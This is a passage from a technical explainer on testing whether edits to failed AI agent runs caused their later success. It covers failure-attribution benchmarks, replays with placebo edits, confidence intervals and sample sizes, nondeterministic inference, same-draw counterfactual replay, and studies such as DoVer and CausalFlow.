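Editing a run does more than add information. Going back removed the wrong click and any note the agent had made about it, and the new line may have prompted the agent to plan again. "Please check your work" might have worked as well as the fact about Mondays. A replay can also give the agent more time. In one log that Ma and colleagues reviewed, the agents had almost solved the task when they reached the maximum number of rounds. Extra rounds alone might have let them finish, whatever the edit contained.

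The agent may also have ignored the edit. It could have skipped the calendar and followed a link labeled "This Saturday". Ma and colleagues frequently saw agents fail to carry out an edited instruction, so success after an edit doesn't show that the agent used it.

The website may also have changed between the two runs. If the museum replaced its calendar with a list of named dates, the agent no longer had to know where the week begins. Other outside conditions can change too. In 12 of 29 real logs, Ma and colleagues noted that a content filter had blocked a call to the language model. If the filter lets the same call through next time, the run may succeed for that reason alone.

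### A different standard or several changes

Sometimes a result seems better because the person has changed what counts as correct. Suppose the second run buys Saturday tickets from a reseller at a higher price. The user is tired by then and accepts them, though an hour earlier they would have called this a failure. Even a benchmark question can be unclear. Ma and colleagues left one out because it allowed two readings of a year.

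The user may also have made several edits at once. For example, they might have added the line about Mondays and told the agent to use the museum's own site, which writes out the day next to each date. Changing the site alone could have been enough, or the agent may have needed both edits.

### A useful edit followed by a failure

The opposite mistake is to reject an edit because the run failed for an unrelated reason. The agent might read the line about Mondays, select Saturday and then fail because the payment page rejects the user's card.

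Ma and colleagues describe a team of agents that got stuck trying to find the first year in which Apple's stock rose above $50. An edit sent the team to the right data service, but script errors and trouble with an access key stopped it from finishing. In another run, the edit told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, where the link it needed was. The agent had no command for that and scrolled down one page instead. After the researchers added the command and improved the agent's handling of PDFs, edits to its instructions were enough to solve the task. Anyone who judged the earlier edits only by their first results would have rejected good ideas.

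### Looking for the decisive error

A developer might try to tell whether the edit worked by reading the log of the failed run. If one step caused the failure and the edit corrected that step, the edit would seem to explain the better result. The search for the step or agent that caused a failure is called failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced its standard benchmark, Who&When, which contains the logs of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Of these, 126 come from teams that a program assembled and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

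Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. The steps before it stay the same, and the steps after it adjust to the correction. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the run after someone corrects the action at step t. The action at step t is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

When a run contains several decisive errors, the benchmark's answer is the earliest one. In the ticket run, either clicking Saturday or noticing the wrong day in the order summary would have prevented the wrong purchase. The benchmark's answer would be the wrong click, because it came first.

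By this definition, whether an error is decisive depends on a run that never took place. Zhang and colleagues relied on three experts, who read the logs and judged which correction would have worked, instead of carrying out the corrected runs. The experts marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain before discussing them. The definition also assumes the corrected run has a single outcome, but a real agent may succeed in some replays after a correction and fail in others.

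Language models were bad at matching these labels in 2025. The best method in the original study named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Some of the errors came from how the logs were presented. Ma and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o sometimes gave a step number beyond the end of the log. Its accuracy on the long logs rose from 6% to 21% when they numbered the steps, and to 24% when they also added the instructions that the experts had followed.

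### Uncertain labels

Ma and colleagues then reviewed the labels for 29 of the long logs and considered 14 of them uncertain. They found three reasons, and some logs had more than one:

- In nine logs, the agents made several attempts with different plans, and each attempt could have its own decisive error. One team scrolled through a web archive, then tried its calendar, and later tried to work out the address of the page it wanted.
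- In five logs, more than one agent could be responsible. In the same archive run, the lead agent told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one.
- In seven logs, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labeled step.

GPT-5 named the labeled step in 53% of the 15 certain cases and 7% of the 14 uncertain ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 24%. Much of the models' apparent misreading may therefore be disagreement about the answer.

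The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. GPT-5's two figures correspond to about eight logs and one log. Ma and colleagues reviewed the labels after comparing them with the models' answers, which may have influenced which labels they doubted. In five of the certain cases, the labeled step is the one where a content filter blocked the model, which is presumably easy to spot. The review is also a second opinion from people reading logs, so it can show that a label is doubtful but not which step was decisive.

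*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 benchmark, combines several annotations of each run and allows that more than one step may have led to the failure. This suits runs with several attempts better than naming a single step, but the labels still come from people's judgment.

### Accuracy in 2026

Newer models match the Who&When labels much more often. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), a model first mapped which steps used the results of which earlier steps. It then followed the map backwards from the failure, checking the original log where necessary. The table shows how often each method named the labeled step when it was not given the task's correct answer.

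| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, reading one step at a time (2025) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, reading the whole log at once | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, with the map | 55.2% | 29.3% |

The best result on the whole benchmark appears to be 52.7%, which *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) achieved with a similar map and the model GLM-5.2. On long logs alone, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 39.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. That is 11 of 28 logs, so it may not be a real improvement on 29.3%.

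Scores are far higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, where Deng and colleagues correctly identified the faulty step in 80.3% of 300 runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". But the errors in Who&When Pro were planted, so every run has a known faulty step, which a developer can't count on in an ordinary failed run.

Some failed runs contain no single step that made success impossible. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied 596 failed runs by customer-service agents. They replayed the actions on a copy of the database and looked for the first change after which the agent could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 runs (11.1%) contained one. In the rest, the agent gave up while the task was still possible, and the researchers labeled the point where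 it stopped. This test is stricter than the one in Who&When, where giving up could itself count as a decisive error.

The same study shows how a high score can mislead. On the data sets it tested, a rule that always picked the last labeled position in a run, without using the log's contents, was right 67% to 96% of the time. For failures with a step that replay could confirm, the same rule did little better than chance.

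### Reading a log to find something to test

Log reading can still be worthwhile, partly because it takes little time or computation. Zhang and colleagues' experts spent about 27 minutes per log on average. A model can read a long log in a single call, which used about 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) in their tests. Log reading works best when the mistake is visible in the text. In one run that Deng and colleagues describe, the agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, another left the film out of the comparison, and the team answered five instead of six. Anyone who compares the table with the later step can see that the film is missing.

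A rough location may be enough to start with. Bakish and colleagues came within three steps of the labeled error in 84% of the short logs. But these logs average only nine steps, and a random guess in a nine-step log would come that close 63% of the time if errors were spread evenly.

Reading logs is more reliable across many runs than for any single run. All three of Zhang and colleagues' early methods correctly identified the browsing agent as the part of Magentic-One that made the most decisive errors, even though they usually named the wrong step. Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with the system's usual procedure. This is good evidence that the diagnoses were useful as a group, though some could still have been wrong.

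Ma and colleagues read logs only to propose what went wrong and what to change, then rerun the agents to test the proposal. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) ranks the evidence in a similar order, with signs of progress during a run as the weakest. Tracing which information a later step used is stronger evidence, but it doesn't establish whether that information changed the outcome. Establishing that requires changing the step and running the agent again.

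The log of the edited run can still narrow down the possible explanations. If the agent never opened the calendar, the fact about Mondays probably didn't help it choose a date. If the site loaded a different calendar, that could also explain the better result. If the log shows the agent repeating the line about Mondays and then clicking Saturday, the agent acted on the edit, but it might have clicked Saturday anyway. To find out how often it would have, the user would need to replay the run several times from the same point without the line.

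## How is an edit tested by running the agent with and without it?

To test an edit, a person restores the run to the moment just before the edit and lets the agent continue from there many times, with the edit in some replays and without it in others. The effect of the edit is the success rate with it minus the success rate without it. If the agent would often have picked the right day on a second try anyway, it will do so in both groups, and those successes will cancel out in the subtraction.

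### The procedure

For the line "the weeks in this calendar start on Monday", a full test has eight steps:

1. Write down what counts as success, such as two Saturday tickets from the museum's own site within 40 steps.
2. Write a placebo edit of similar form and length that leaves out the correction. The line "the tickets on this site arrive as PDF files" would do.
3. Decide how many replays to run in each group.
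4. Restore the state just before the edit and check it against the original.
5. Run the replays with the edit, with no edit and with the placebo edit, in shuffled order and with the same model, tools and step limit.
6. Score each replay without knowing which group it belongs to.
7. Report the difference between the success rates, with an interval that allows for chance.
8. Count the edited replays in which the agent acted on the edit.

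Defining success before the replays keeps a tired user from accepting a reseller's tickets in one and rejecting them in another. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that reruns agents from chosen steps. The paper recommends scoring with fixed rules, because a language model acting as judge adds its own errors. A person scoring the replays should see only the final order, since the log would show whether a replay included the line about Mondays.

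Shuffling the order of the runs guards against changes over time. If all the no-edit reruns happened in the morning and all the edited replays in the afternoon, a change to the website at noon would look like an effect of the edit.

The original failed run doesn't belong in the no-edit group, because the user picked it for having failed. If a single success that looked like luck prompted the test, that run doesn't belong in the edited group either.

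Existing debugging tools support parts of this test. A developer using AGDebugger can go back to an earlier message and rerun the agent from there without an edit. Epperson and colleagues suggest running the same edit several times to see whether the result is consistent.

DoVer, the automatic debugger by Ma and colleagues, runs each edit three times and compares the results with the original failed run. It treats the diagnosis behind the edit as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, whether or not the agent followed the edit. If the agent would succeed in 30% of reruns without the edit, a useless edit would pass this test 22% of the time. The risk is much smaller on tasks that the agent almost never completes unaided.

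### Restoring a state

A log of messages is often not enough to replay a run, because the agent's next action depends on more than the messages.

| Part of the state | What to save | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Every message, its sender and the results of tools | A shortened history gives the agent less to work from |
| Settings | Instructions, tools, model name and temperature | The provider may have updated the model since |
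| Files | A copy of the working folder | Files from later steps may give away work the agent hasn't done yet |
| Browser | Page address, scroll position, logins and shopping cart | The page may load with different content |
| Outside world | Usually nothing | Payments and sent messages remain |

AGDebugger saves copies of the state, called checkpoints. Each agent needs one function to save its state and another to load it. Ma and colleagues adapted the tool so that a program, instead of a developer working by hand, could save a checkpoint at each step, load one from an earlier failed run, change a message and resume.

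They also added checkpoints to a second system, in which several agents solve math problems together. After every turn, the system saves only the first two rows of the table, because these agents have no files or websites to restore. The work took one engineer a few days and about a thousand lines of code.

Web pages are harder to restore. AGDebugger's checkpoints record where the browsing agent was, but not the programs running inside the page or the data on the site's servers. Epperson and colleagues call this "good enough". They argue that a full copy would probably be impossible to restore and that the agent will look at the page again before it continues.

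This policy might not be good enough for the ticket run. If the selected date exists only in the page's memory, the reopened page would show no date selected, while the agent's notes still read "Saturday selected". The comparison would still be fair because this flaw affects every group equally, but it would measure how well the edit works in a situation that never arose in the original run.

Shah's tool checks its replays by reporting how often the agent repeats the recorded action. With a hosted model, a mismatch may be ordinary variation. Shah found that a model repeated its actions exactly when it ran on the user's own computer, handled one request at a time, and used a fixed random seed (the number that determines a computer's sequence of random draws). On such a setup, a mismatch would suggest that the state was restored incorrectly.

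### Payments and sent mail

Restoring a checkpoint can't undo a payment or unsend an email. If the ticket run is replayed 60 times with a real card, the agent could buy 120 tickets. The original purchase can also affect the replays, for instance if the museum's site shows the agent the user's existing orders.

Shah avoids the problem by using simulated tools and excludes real tools with lasting effects from the method's scope. For the ticket run, a developer could build a fake payment page that charges nothing. It would be simpler to stop each replay at the order summary and score the day shown there, but that would wrongly fail runs in which the agent would have noticed the mistake on the summary and gone back.

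### Choosing where to restart

No-edit reruns can also show how late in a run an edit could still help. For each step, Shah keeps everything before it, has the same model choose that step again, and lets the agent continue many times. Redoing an early step also redoes every later one, so a harmless early step can look responsible for the failure. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which redoing it still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain.

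In the ticket run, reruns from just before the click on the date might succeed 30% of the time, while reruns from after the payment might never succeed. If reruns from the order summary also nearly always fail, the click is the last point where starting again helps. A later edit would have to do more than give the agent another try. Shah tested the method on small invented processes with a known cause, so its accuracy on real failures is still unknown.

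### Why replays differ even at temperature zero

Hosted models' outputs still vary with the temperature set to zero, so one replay per group is not enough. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why the outputs vary.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts first. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives the same answers every time, so the cause in this case isn't parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as many people believe.

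A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the set of requests changes from one batch to the next. The size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added, so one user's answer depends on how busy the server is.

To measure the variation, the lab sent one model the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". This difference hardly matters in a short biography, but it can grow over the many steps of an agent's run.

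The lab then rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar change to SGLang, a program for running models on one's own servers. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, which makes runs repeatable above temperature zero.

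These methods require control of the server, so someone testing an agent on a hosted model has to run many replays in each group, at any temperature setting.

One replay per group isn't enough, even on a repeatable server. It shows exactly what the edit did along one path, but a tiny change in wording can send the agent down another path, so the placebo edit might have done the same. Running both groups with many seeds shows how often the edit helps. Repeatable runs are useful mainly because another person can reproduce each result and check the test for mistakes.

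### Fourteen successes against six

Suppose 14 of 20 replays with the line about Mondays succeed, compared with 6 of 20 reruns without it. The effect is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, or 40 percentage points.

A method that the statistician Robert Newcombe published in 1998 gives a 95% interval for this difference. It starts with a separate interval for each success rate, called a Wilson interval, which contains the true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. With the edit, the interval runs from 0.481 to 0.855. Without it, the interval runs from 0.145 to 0.519. Newcombe's method then combines the distances between the observed rates and the ends of their intervals:

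lower end = 0.40 − √((0.70 − 0.481)² + (0.519 − 0.30)²) = 0.09

upper end = 0.40 + √((0.855 − 0.70)² + (0.30 − 0.145)²) = 0.62

The edit very probably helps, but the data fit a gain of 9 points almost as well as a gain of 62. The interval for the difference excludes zero, so the slight overlap between the two Wilson intervals is not a sign that there is no real difference.

Suppose that 9 of 20 replays with the placebo edit succeed. The real edit then beats the placebo by 25 percentage points, and the placebo beats no edit by 15, which would suggest that part of the benefit came from adding any line at all. But Newcombe's interval for the 25-point difference runs from −5 to 50 points, so the test would show that the edit works, not that it works because of the fact about Mondays. That distinction matters to a developer deciding what to write in the agent's permanent instructions, though it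 may not matter to a user who just wants tickets.

The result also depends on the choice of placebo. Using the line about PDF files tests whether the correction does better than just adding text. "Please check your work" would be a tougher comparison because it prompts the agent to look at the calendar again.

A placebo doesn't rule out every other explanation for an edit's effect. In DoVer, the model that writes the edits sees the task's correct answer, so an edit can contain a hint about the answer as well as a correction. If the placebo has no hint, comparing it with the edit can't show whether the correction or the hint caused the effect.

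### How many replays to run

The number of replays depends on how small an effect the test should be able to detect. A common standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the test would detect a real effect of the chosen size 80% of the time and would report an effect 5% of the time if there were none. If p₀ is the success rate without the edit, p₁ the rate with it and p̄ their average, each group needs about

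n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

| Success without the edit | Success with the edit | Replays per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 24 |
| 30% | 60% | 42 |
| 30% | 50% | 93 |
| 30% | 40% | 356 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of replays needed to detect it. With only 20 replays per group, a test would miss a real rise from 30% to 60% about half the time, so finding no clear effect would be weak evidence that the edit had none.

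When a small test does detect an effect, its estimate also tends to be too large. If 6 of 20 no-edit reruns succeed, Newcombe's interval excludes zero only when at least 13 of the 20 edited replays succeed. That is a difference of at least 35 points, so if the true effect is 20 points, any estimate that meets this threshold will overstate it.

Adding replays until the interval excludes zero makes false alarms more common, because each new look at the data is another chance to mistake noise for an effect. Deciding the number of replays in advance prevents this increase.

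Three groups of 42 make 126 replays, which is too much effort for a one-off task like buying a pair of museum tickets. It makes more sense for an edit that a developer plans to reuse. Otherwise, five reruns without the edit are an easy first check. If all five succeed, the true success rate without the edit is probably above 57%, so the original failure may have been bad luck. If all five fail, the rate is probably below 43%, so a correction has room to help.

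### Replays that ignored the edit

Suppose the logs show that the agent acted on the line about Mondays in 16 of the 20 edited replays, an uptake of 80%. If the other four replays gained nothing from the line, the whole effect came from those 16. The effect among replays that acted on the edit is then

0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50

A user deciding whether to add the line needs the 40-point figure, because the agent will ignore the line in some replays. The 50-point figure is more useful to a developer deciding whether it is worth making the agent follow instructions more reliably. Dividing the ends of the interval in the same way gives roughly 0.11 to 0.77, and the true range is somewhat wider because the uptake is also an estimate.

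The division depends on three assumptions:

- **An ignored edit changed nothing.** This fails if the new line made the agent plan again even though it never used the fact about Mondays.
- **No-edit reruns didn't do the same thing unprompted.** If uptake means reading the first column as Monday, some agents will work that out alone. Suppose 20% do. The divisor is then the difference in uptake, 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, and the result is 0.67. This version also assumes that the line never discourages an agent from reading the calendar correctly.
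- **The count of uptake is right.** DoVer has a language model compare the logs and decide whether the agent carried out the edit. If the true uptake is 60% rather than 80%, the effect among those replays is 67 points instead of 50.

Simply comparing the 16 replays that acted on the edit with all the no-edit reruns can give a badly wrong result. Suppose the four replays that ignored the edit did so because they followed a link labeled "This Saturday", and all four succeeded. The other 16 then had 10 successes, or 62.5%, which is only 32.5 points above the no-edit rate of 30%. But about four of the no-edit reruns would have followed the same link and succeeded. That leaves two successes among the 16 no-edit reruns that used the calendar, or 12.5%. Comparing the two groups of 16 gives a difference of 50 points again.

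Knowing whether the agent followed a failed edit also helps to interpret the failure. In one of Ma and colleagues' cases, DoVer attributed a failure to the browsing agent not finding a data file, and the edit was an instruction to open it. The agent opened the file, but the run still failed because the agent had already opened it in the original run. DoVer counts a diagnosis as refuted only when, in at least two of three runs, the agents carry out the edit but make little or no further progress. If the agents don't follow the edit and the runs fail, DoVer classifies the result as inconclusive.

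### Whether the edit made the difference in one run

The 40-point effect is an average over many replays. A user who edited one run and now has Saturday tickets may want to know whether that run would have failed without the edit. The user can't fully determine this from the experiment, because each replay runs either with the edit or without it.

In principle, there are four possibilities for any replay. The edit may rescue it, spoil it, or make no difference to a success or to a failure. The observed rates of 70% and 30% fit many mixtures of these. The two most extreme are:

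| What the edit does | Fewest rescues | Most rescues |
|---|---|---|
| Turns a failure into a success | 40% | 70% |
| Turns a success into a failure | 0% | 30% |
| Nothing, the replay succeeds either way | 30% | 0% |
| Nothing, the replay fails either way | 30% | 0% |

Both columns give 70% success with the edit and 30% without it. The share of replays that would fail without the edit but succeed with it is therefore at least 40%, the difference between the two success rates. It can't be higher than the success rate with the edit or the failure rate without it, which are both 70% here. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published general bounds of this kind in 2000.

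For the user with Saturday tickets, only the share among successful edited runs matters. Dividing by 0.70 puts that share between 57% and 100%. If the two success rates are accurate, the edit more likely than not made the difference.

More replays would make those rates more precise, but the range for the share of rescues would remain. If the edit never spoils a run, that share is exactly 40%. An edit that supplies a true fact about the calendar might almost never spoil a run, but interventions in general do. Unless we assume the edit never spoils a run, the recovery and disruption rates are also uncertain. In this example, the recovery rate could be anywhere from 57% to 100%, and the disruption rate from 0% to 100%.

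### Replaying with the same random draws

A developer could find out what would have happened in one particular run by replaying it with the same random numbers, so that only the edit differs. Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed a way to do this for sequences of decisions in 2019. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models.

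The method uses a sampler called Gumbel-Max. For every token the model could write next, the sampler draws a random number from the standard Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest total. Each token's chance of being picked is exactly its probability under the model. To replay the run, the developer reuses the same random numbers and lets the probabilities change.

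Suppose that without the edit the agent gives the last column of the calendar a 60% chance and the Saturday column 40%, and that the random draws are 0.3 and 0.5.

| Version of the run | Total for the last column | Total for the Saturday column | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (60% and 40%) | −0.51 + 0.3 = −0.21 | −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42 | Sunday |
| Line about Mondays (10% and 90%) | −2.30 + 0.3 = −2.00 | −0.11 + 0.5 = 0.39 | Saturday |
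| Useless edit (70% and 30%) | −0.36 + 0.3 = −0.06 | −1.20 + 0.5 = −0.70 | Sunday |

When the runs with and without the edit use the same random draws, only the line about Mondays changes the agent's choice. With fresh draws, the agent would have chosen Saturday 30% of the time after the useless edit, and the edit would have seemed to correct the choice.

Reusing the seed restarts the random numbers from the beginning, so if the edited text has a different length, each draw lands on a different token. Chatzi and colleagues avoid this by saving the state of the random number generator at every token, which takes very little memory.

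Researchers tested the method on two small models by changing one word in an answer and having the model rewrite the rest. Across 2,000 questions, the new text stayed closer to the original when the model reused the original random draws than when it used fresh ones. In one story, they changed Captain Lyra's name to Maeve. With fresh draws, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the same draws, the model repeated the original's next sentence word for word, but the story still ended differently. A seemingly irrelevant edit can therefore change the result even when the random draws are held fixed.

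The method adds an assumption about how the model samples at random, because samplers with the same probabilities can imply different answers about what would have happened. Suppose an agent gives Friday a 30% chance, Saturday 30% and Sunday 40%, and picks Saturday. An edit changes the chances to 10%, 40% and 50%. Under Gumbel-Max, the agent is certain to pick Saturday again, because Saturday's chance grew by a third, proportionally more than Sunday's, while Friday's fell.

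Another sampler might lay the three days end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draw a single number. If it draws 0.58, it picks Saturday before the edit, when Saturday covers 0.3 to 0.6, and Sunday after the edit, when Saturday covers 0.1 to 0.5. Both samplers produce the same success rates, so counting successes and failures can't show which one gives the right answer about the original run.

Gumbel-Max guarantees that the choice changes only if some other option became more likely relative to the original one, a property called counterfactual stability. Assuming this property is plausible for many edits, but Chatzi and colleagues cite later work by Haugh and Singal, who argue that the assumption must be justified for each application and that it sometimes allows outcomes it should exclude. The guarantee can also fail when a model samples only from its most likely tokens, a common practice.

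Same-draw replay has further problems when used on agents. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that it always makes the original token more likely to appear again. This is reasonable when the words keep their meaning, but an edit can change which words are right. If the edit moves the agent to a calendar whose weeks start on Sunday, "click the last column" becomes the right action, and repeating the old words is weak evidence of whether the agent has understood the change. Shah notes that it is hard to match up random draws once two runs have diverged, and leaves the problem for later work. The draws also cover only the model's choices, so a page that fails to load in one run but not the other still spoils the comparison.

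Most people couldn't use the method on a hosted model because they can't save its random draws. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) offers a way to infer draws that fit an existing text, but this requires the model's probabilities for each token. A developer who runs the model with a Gumbel-Max sampler and saves the draws can find out what that software would have written without the edit. With a different sampler, the agent might behave the same on average but give a different result for what this run would have produced without the edit.

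## What have tests of edits found?

In three studies from 2025 and 2026, language models edited failed runs. The studies then either checked whether the agent succeeded or had a model predict whether it would. They report success rates of 18% to 52% after the edits, depending on the tasks. None reports replaying the runs from the same point without the edit, so it is unknown how often the edit caused the success.

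### How DoVer tests a diagnosis

DoVer, the automatic debugger by Ma and colleagues, works on failed runs by teams of agents. It has four stages:

1. A language model splits the log wherever the agents make a new plan. Each plan, together with the steps that carry it out, is called a trial.
2. For each trial, the model names the step and the agent that went wrong and gives a reason.
3. The model turns this diagnosis into an edit. It can rewrite part of the plan or the lead agent's instruction to another agent, but it can't give an agent new tools.
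4. The system restores the state before the faulty step, inserts the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each edit.

In one run, the agents had to find a picture of a city in a NASA archive, work out who the city was named after, and name the architects of a Chicago building named after the same person. The browsing agent scrolled through the archive without finding the picture. The edit was an instruction to search the first week of August 2015 for "city lights" or "horizon". The agents then found the city, Marquette, and gave the right answer.

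DoVer also measures partial progress when a benchmark includes a human solution. A model reduces the solution to at most five milestones and counts how many the agents reached before and after the edit. Progress is the increase divided by the number of milestones. DoVer then gives each diagnosis one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Validated | At least two of the three replays succeed |
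| Partially validated | Fewer than two succeed, but in at least two the agents carry out the edit and gain 20 points of progress |
| Refuted | Fewer than two succeed, and in at least two the agents carry out the edit but gain no more than 20 points |
| Inconclusive | Anything else |

A gain of exactly one milestone out of five fits both of the middle definitions.

Ma and colleagues tested DoVer on four sets of tasks. Two come from the long logs in Who&When and include the hardest questions. Another, GSMPlus, consists of math problems, which a different team of agents solved.

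| Tasks | Trials edited | Replays that succeeded | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web tasks) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA questions in Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other GAIA questions, Level 1 | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

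The success rates are per replay, not per task. A failed run on the GAIA questions in Who&When had about four trials, so each task got around twelve chances. The 49% for GSMPlus also excludes the 73 of 214 failed runs for which DoVer produced no edit. A model sometimes wrongly labels a failed run as having no mistake.

Average progress was 15.7 points on the Level 1 questions, 8.8 points on the GAIA questions in Who&When, and zero on AssistantBench. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some edits may have set the agents back.

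### Edits that the agents couldn't carry out

Between 29% and 67% of the diagnoses stayed inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't do what the edit asked, such as jump to the bottom of an article. After Ma and colleagues improved the browsing agent's tools, the agents used DoVer's edits to solve three tasks that had previously been inconclusive. Ma and colleagues don't report how the agents did on those tasks with the new tools but no edit, so the tools alone may have been enough.

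One refuted diagnosis involved a question about a Florida commuter train's arrival time. It blamed the browsing agent for not finding a data file that the agent had already opened. The refutation is correct, but anyone who checked the log would have seen the mistake without a replay.

Other refutations are less certain because each replay tests the diagnosis and the edit together. If the model finds the right fault but writes a poor edit, the agents may follow it and still fail.

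### How many useless edits would pass

A useless edit would be validated about 22% of the time if reruns without any edit succeeded 30% of the time, but 2.8% of the time if they succeeded 10% of the time. The DoVer paper reports no such reruns, even in its appendices, so readers have to estimate their success rate from other figures.

For the two harder sets, the best substitute comes from Ma and colleagues, who restarted 57 tasks with a recorded failure from the beginning. Five (8.8%) succeeded. If every task had that chance of success, a useless edit would pass 2.2% of the time. If most of the tasks never succeeded and a few usually did, up to about 10% of useless edits could pass. DoVer validated 27 of 171 diagnoses (15.8%), more than either figure.

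The 8.8% estimate is rough, since five successes in 57 runs are compatible with a true rate from 4% to 19%. The tasks that DoVer edited had already failed twice, so their success rate is probably below 8.8%. A replay also differs from a fresh start because it keeps the misleading history from before the edit.

In another test, smaller models did the diagnosing and editing on the GAIA questions in Who&When. With Qwen3-8B, 11.3% of the replays succeeded, or 14.3% when its instructions included three examples of good edits. With Qwen3-32B, 16.9% succeeded, compared with 17.6% for GPT-4o. If Qwen3-8B's edits did no harm on average, reruns without edits would have succeeded at most about 11% of the time. The models didn't all edit the same trials, which weakens the comparison.

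On the harder sets, then, DoVer's edits probably rescued some runs, though the size of the effect is unknown. The Level 1 results are harder to interpret. The agents solved 19 of those 45 tasks (42%) on the first run, and they had failed each of the other 26 only once. If every task had the same 42% chance of success, 38% of useless edits would pass, which is more than the 35% that DoVer validated. The tasks surely differ in difficulty, so the true figure is lower, but we can't tell from the paper how much lower. The GSMPlus results are uncertain for the same reason, since the agents solved 91% of the problems on the first attempt and some of the failures may have been bad luck.

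### Two methods that rescued nothing

Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two self-correction methods. In one, a model criticized the final answer and wrote a new one. In the other, the agents received the criticism as an extra message and worked for one more round. Neither method corrected any of the 26 failed runs on the GAIA questions in Who&When.

This is a reasonable reply to the suspicion that any second try would have worked. If each attempt had a 17.6% chance of success, the chance of 26 failures in a row would be less than 1%. A lower success rate is still possible, since at 5% per attempt, all 26 would fail about a quarter of the time.

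But both methods start at the end of the log, after the agents have gone wrong and often after a long search. DoVer goes back to an earlier step and removes everything after it, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of going back from the benefit of the edit. Rerunning from the same step without an edit would separate them.

DoVer's edits may also owe some of their success to the correct answer, which the editing model sees but has instructions not to reveal.

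### Replacing one step at a time

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, skip the initial diagnosis and test the steps of a failed run one by one. The method is for single agents. For each step except the last, a language model writes K alternative versions, with K set to 3 in the main experiments. The system puts in one version, redoes the later steps and checks the outcome. The step's Causal Responsibility Score is

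CRS = 1 if at least one of the K versions turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise

When several versions work, CausalFlow keeps the one that changes the fewest words. It stores the wrong step and the corrected one as a pair, which developers could use to train a model.

Bonagiri and colleagues report that CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). They compared it with Self-Refine, which repeatedly criticizes and rewrites a whole answer, and Self-Reflection, which analyzes the error and answers again.

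| Tasks | CausalFlow | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection | How CausalFlow's outcomes were decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 52.4% | 2.9% | 21.3% | A model predicted them |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 41.2% | 80.3% | 56.4% | The system ran the code |
| SealQA Hard (web questions) | 21.9% | 16.7% | 17.3% | A model judged the changed run |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web questions) | 44.5% | 3.8% | 6.7% | A model judged the changed run |

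Of CausalFlow's 555 repairs, only the 201 on programming tasks were tested by real re-execution. One passage in an appendix says the math problems were re-executed too, but the main text and the description of that experiment say a model predicted the outcomes. Liu and Li's survey ranks replay as the strongest evidence and places CausalFlow in that category. This is too generous for the other 354 repairs, because a model that predicts success may assume that the rest of the run goes well, while a real agent could make another mistake.

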